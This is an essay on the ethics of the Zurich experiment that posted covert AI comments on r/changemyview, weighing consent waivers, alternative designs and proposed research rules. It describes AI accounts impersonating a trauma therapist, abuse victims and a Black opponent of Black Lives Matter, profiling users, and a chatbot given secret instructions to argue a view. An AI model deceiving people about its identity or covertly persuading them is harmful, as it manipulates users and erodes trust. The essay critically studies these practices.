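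Lee also wrote that Reddit was "in the process of reaching out" to the university and the research team with "formal legal demands". A legal demand is usually a letter telling the recipient to do something or to stop, often under threat of a lawsuit, but it does not itself start a court case. Several outlets reported that Reddit was considering legal action, and its public statement went no further than that.

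Lee did not respond when The Washington Post asked what the demands might be, and a Reddit spokesperson declined to comment further to NBC. Neither side appears to have made the demands or their outcome public, and no lawsuit appears to have followed. If Reddit relied on its user agreement, it would also have faced the question that held up the data protection commissioner: whether the university was responsible for accounts that it said none of its staff had run. Reddit may have had little left to demand, since the researchers had abandoned both the paper and the data within days.

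## Whether the study could be justified without consent

The researchers never published a full ethical defence of the experiment, but they gave most of one in their message to the moderators, their replies on the forum and the draft. It amounts to this argument:

1. Malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion, so society needs to know how persuasive it is in real discussions.
2. People may behave differently when they know they are in a study, so only unaware users can give a realistic answer.
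3. The risk was minimal, because the users had invited counterarguments and a researcher checked every comment before it went up.
4. The team would disclose the experiment to the community afterwards.
5. Therefore the team could run the experiment without asking anyone first.

The team stated the first four points fairly openly. It wrote on the forum that "an unaware setting was necessary" for a realistic test, as The Atlantic reported, and told the moderators that it had chosen "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". MacGregor told Community Signal that the team also argued that people see similar comments online all the time.

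The conclusion follows only if those four points are enough to replace consent. Ethics committees already decide such questions using the waiver of consent, which lets researchers study people without asking them first if the study meets certain conditions.

### The conditions for a waiver

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described four tests for research without consent in an August 2025 interview with Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. The US federal rules are similar, though they presumably did not bind the Zurich team. The table compares her tests with the US criteria listed in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025).

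| | Hurst | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Only the sort of risk people face in daily life | No more than minimal risk |
| Necessity | No other scientific method can answer the question | The research is not practicable without the waiver |
| Value | The likely knowledge is worth the waiver | Not among the waiver criteria |
| Rights | Not a separate test | The waiver does not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare |
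| Debriefing | As soon as possible, with reasons and a chance to withdraw data | Further information afterwards, whenever appropriate |

Hurst's necessity condition is stricter than the US one, though the two look similar. Researchers can meet the US condition by showing that their own study would not work with consent. To meet Hurst's, they must also show that no other study could answer the same question.

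### Whether the risk was low

Arguing with strangers is an ordinary risk, and the original posters had invited others to argue with them. Jaidka and Ahmed reproduce an AI comment defending the seasoning of Costco's roast chicken. If all the comments had been like that, the study would probably have passed the risk test.

Hurst thought that the trauma therapist persona probably disqualified the study, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. The team could fairly reply that people often do on Reddit, but whether that reply works depends on whose daily life is the standard. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy *Waiver or alteration of informed consent and HIPAA authorization* uses the daily life of the average person in the general population, not that of the research subject. Even by Reddit's standards, a false counsellor is a separate risk, because someone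 with a history of abuse might act on the advice.

Only the original posters had invited people to argue with them, and anyone could also read the comments, including rape survivors who came across a discussion of sexual violence. Sen and colleagues point out that researchers who run bots in public cannot control who interacts with them.

The researchers checked each comment and wrote that none advocated harmful positions, but The Atlantic found AI-written comments arguing that the "controlled demolition" theory of the 9/11 attacks had some merit.

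According to Retraction Watch, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote that manipulating people through deception is not low risk and that the users' reaction showed harm. The reaction shows that many people felt wronged once they knew about the experiment, but not how much distress the comments caused when people first read them. The researchers could not know that either, because nobody surveyed the posters.

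Hurst said that if she had reviewed the plan in advance, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. That is a better excuse for the committee than for the researchers, who read every comment before posting it. When the AI first posed as an abuse victim, they could have rejected the comment, changed the prompt or gone back to the committee.

### Whether another design could have answered the question

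The moderators argued that OpenAI had already studied the question without experimenting on people without their consent. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report on OpenAI's o1 models, describes a test that used existing posts from r/changemyview. Models wrote replies to the posts, and human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of both these replies and ones written by people. OpenAI placed GPT-4o and three o1 models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning an AI reply had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of being rated above a randomly chosen human one. These figures are not comparable with the Zurich percentiles, which are based on deltas.

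This design puts no poster at risk, but it can't show whether the person who held the view would have changed their mind, because people more readily call an argument persuasive when it challenges someone else's opinion.

Other researchers have hidden the AI from people who had agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues did this, and so did *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), whose participants learned at the end whether their persuader had been a person or an AI. Such experiments measure real changes of mind and need no waiver of consent. However, the participants still know they are in a study, which was the Zurich team's objection to this approach.

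A November 2026 study by Velez and colleagues came closer to everyday conditions. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks, and after four weeks randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The secret arguments had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end.

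The covert effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But participants with more predicted openings were no more persuaded, and the mentions were usually brief.

In an earlier pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly argued for its benefits to mental health. Compared with a chatbot that gave both sides, this one moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of covert persuasion on views of basic income, though little of the change remained nine weeks later. A chatbot can therefore persuade people without disclosing its aim when they discuss the subject itself, as they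 do on r/changemyview.

All participants had given informed consent, and the researchers had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. Participants did not know the topic or which group they were in. Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt, a US category for research that does not need full committee review. In the pilot, the researchers instructed the chatbot to drop its argument if a user showed distress. The paper's ethics statement covers consent and monitoring for unsafe conversations but does not describe a debriefing, so the study is not clearly a model of how to meet Hurst's fourth test.

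The tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion supports the Zurich team's suspicion that laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary life. But Velez and colleagues found this gap with participants' consent. Their design cannot measure persuasion by an AI that people take for a human stranger, because participants knew they were using a chatbot. None of these alternatives tests that deception on people who don't know they are in a study. The claim of necessity is therefore correct for this narrow question, but much weaker for the general question of whether AI can change people's views.

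As a compromise, the team could also have asked the forum whether it would accept some deceptive posts for research over the coming months. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article cited the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argues that people can consent to a type of secret without learning the details. The reader suspected that the forum would have said no. A refusal would have stopped the experiment there, but expecting one is a poor reason to waive consent, because consent exists to let people refuse.

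### Value and debriefing

A study's value has to be judged by what it could reasonably have been expected to add. The moderators wrote that the research demonstrated nothing new, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that its general finding matched laboratory experiments. But a field test that agrees with laboratory results is still informative, because it could have disagreed. A better objection is that the experiment had no comparison group, so it could never have shown how many additional minds the AI changed, and the team could have known that before posting anything.

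Michelle Meyer and Christopher Chabris offer a more general defence of experiments without consent. They argue that it is sometimes more ethical to test two practices on people without asking them than to impose one untested practice on everyone (summarised on the Petrie-Flom Center's website, 2015). This is a good argument when an organisation is going to impose some practice on its users anyway, but the Zurich team did not run the forum and had no practices to choose between. Without the study, the roughly 1,500 posters would not have had its bots in their threads.

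The team can partly defend its debriefing. It planned from the start to tell the community, and MacGregor described its answers to the moderators' questions as "extremely forthcoming". But someone who argued with a bot in November did not learn of it until late April. The published parts of the team's message did not include an option to withdraw data, and after the apology MacGregor still did not know whether the moderators could notify everyone who had interacted with the accounts.

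Withdrawing data would not have undone the persuasion. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports studies in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories. The participants had consented, knew that the information might be inaccurate, and had to complete a structured correction before leaving. The Zurich team could have sent each poster a private correction once the discussion was over, but word would probably have spread and ended the experiment early.

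### Consent, personas and profiling

The missing consent, the false personas and the profiling are separate problems, and fixing any two would still leave the third, though critics usually condemn them together.

The case for a waiver would have been much better if the AI had claimed no identity and had seen only the post. The users would still have been in an experiment without knowing it, on a forum that bans undisclosed AI, but they could have judged the arguments on their merits. Facebook's emotional contagion study is a rough precedent. For a week in 2012, the company changed how much positive content people saw in their News Feeds to find out whether this affected what they posted. That study also caused a scandal, but Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Reddit experiment "felt a lot more personal".

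Of the study's methods, profiling depends most on consent. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, so the new one could personalise its answers with information they had chosen to share. Without consent, profiling is objectionable even if no comment follows, because it means guessing a stranger's ethnicity and politics from posts written for other reasons. Profiling was also unnecessary for the main question, which the generic condition alone could have answered.

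The personas are the hardest part to defend, because the participants' consent would not have answered the whole objection to them. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) counts the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated among those the researchers wronged. An invented Black opponent of Black Lives Matter would briefly mislead a few people in a closed study with a debriefing, but on a public forum his comments stay up, and readers can take them as evidence of what some Black men think.

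The team did not compare comments with and without invented personas, so it deceived people about who was speaking without learning what the deception added. The team could reply that a realistic test must use invented personas because real propagandists do, but that would be a reason to make the comparison.

### Permission from the forum

Hurst holds that researchers need the community's permission even when a committee waives individual consent. This requirement was originally meant for research in rural communities. She compares the moderators to a school's administration, whose permission researchers seek before studying the pupils. She would have required the moderators' authorisation, and they have said they would have refused, so under her conditions the experiment would not have taken place on r/changemyview.

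Such a rule is meant to address harms that fall on the group. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. MacGregor argued on Community Signal that the researchers had considered trauma to individuals but thought too little about the community. He also regretted that people now distrusted the researchers best equipped to help forums deal with AI.

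Another commenter on Retraction Watch's article replied that the experiment had only broken a trust that was "misplaced to begin with". This has some merit, since MacGregor himself said that the moderators were shutting down bots daily, and users were better informed after the disclosure than before it. But the team could have warned them about bots without adding 34 accounts. Nobody has measured how far trust or participation fell, so the size of the harm to the forum is unknown.

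Requiring permission would give moderators and companies a veto, and some would misuse it. In August 2021, Facebook cut off the accounts and data access of Laura Edelson's research team at New York University, which the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022) says inspired its founding. The underlying problem, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), is that the companies regulators may need to control also hold the data needed to study them.

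This objection is strong against a company's veto but weaker against a veto held by volunteers with no product to protect. The moderators of r/changemyview had helped with earlier studies, and one of them, DuhChappers, told Retraction Watch that they were happy to provide data but would not accept the manipulation of members. Still, volunteers can have something to hide, and a study of whether moderators treat some users unfairly could hardly depend on their approval. In such a case, a committee could overrule them, provided the researchers who wanted to do the study did not make the decision.

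It is also unclear whether moderators speak for their users. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a British team that analysed posts from r/schizophrenia without the approval its rules required, and retracted the paper after complaints. The moderators then polled the users, who kept the approval rule. The moderators also introduced a tag for opting out of research, but nobody used it. Users may have trusted the moderators to decide, or few of them may have minded being studied. The British team had only read posts, so the case for asking first is stronger when researchers intervene, as the Zurich team did.

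### Whether to publish the results

The CMV Mod Team argued that publishing the paper would encourage further intrusions and that losing it was a reasonable consequence for the researchers. MacGregor feared that publication in a prominent journal would turn the forum into "just another sandbox for researchers". Academics depend on publications, so losing one probably matters more to them than a warning letter.

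One argument for publication is that suppressing a result does not undo the experiment and can leave the public worse informed. The Atlantic called it "its own sort of shame" that nobody would fully assess the findings. The draft was already circulating, so the decision not to publish left its most striking claim in the news without published methods or peer review.

The later release of the AI comments let Jaidka and Ahmed study the persuasion tactics without rewarding the original team. They argued that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk from persuasive AI. But the released comments are not labeled by experimental condition, so they cannot replace the missing analysis.

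The case for withholding the paper was good because other researchers could learn most of the same things with consent, and they have since done so. The case would be harder to make if the results were reliable and could not be obtained any other way. Even then, an independent group could publish the data and explain how the team collected them, without giving the original researchers credit.

### Proposed rules for persuasion research

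In its 2025 statement, which Gilbert co-wrote, the Coalition asks ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to be especially vigilant about research with generative AI. This is too vague to serve as a rule. The Zurich committee was already worried about the study, but vigilance did not help it decide which conditions to insist on. Journals could do more, because they can refuse a paper even when a committee's advice is not binding.

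Jaidka and Ahmed suggest more specific measures: consultation with communities, transparency about AI authorship, and a ban on impersonating identities in places where people debate. The ban would be easy to check, and the Zurich study could have followed it with little loss. A strict transparency rule would go too far if it also covered experiments with consent, like those of Hackenburg and colleagues. Consultation would have informed the moderators, but it might not have stopped the team from going ahead over their objections.

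Sen and colleagues borrow requirements from medical challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Those researchers must record failed attempts to use other methods, plan for risks to third parties and involve the public in proportion to the danger. The first requirement would have forced the Zurich team to explain, before posting anything on Reddit, why a study with consent was not good enough.

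Sen and colleagues also want researchers to follow participants for longer, because even a study with consent can change beliefs. They cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan, which found that asking people about conspiracy theories in a survey raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered an alternative explanation alongside each theory. Follow-up would let researchers measure harm instead of guessing at it, but it is difficult with anonymous users and impossible with readers who never comment.

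MacGregor proposed a committee with the power to reject studies. This would have helped only if the committee had used that power, but Hurst's two conditions would have given it specific requirements to enforce: authorisation from the moderators, and a debriefing with a chance to withdraw data.

University committees do not review experiments by companies, and the Coalition believes companies are running many more covert tests of generative AI with even less oversight. The Coalition therefore also asks regulators to require transparency about digital experiments on the public, and points to Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act as a model. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency above any other factor in social media experiments, including their purpose. A disclosure law would apply to companies that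 do not need a committee's approval, though it would not have required the Zurich team to get consent.
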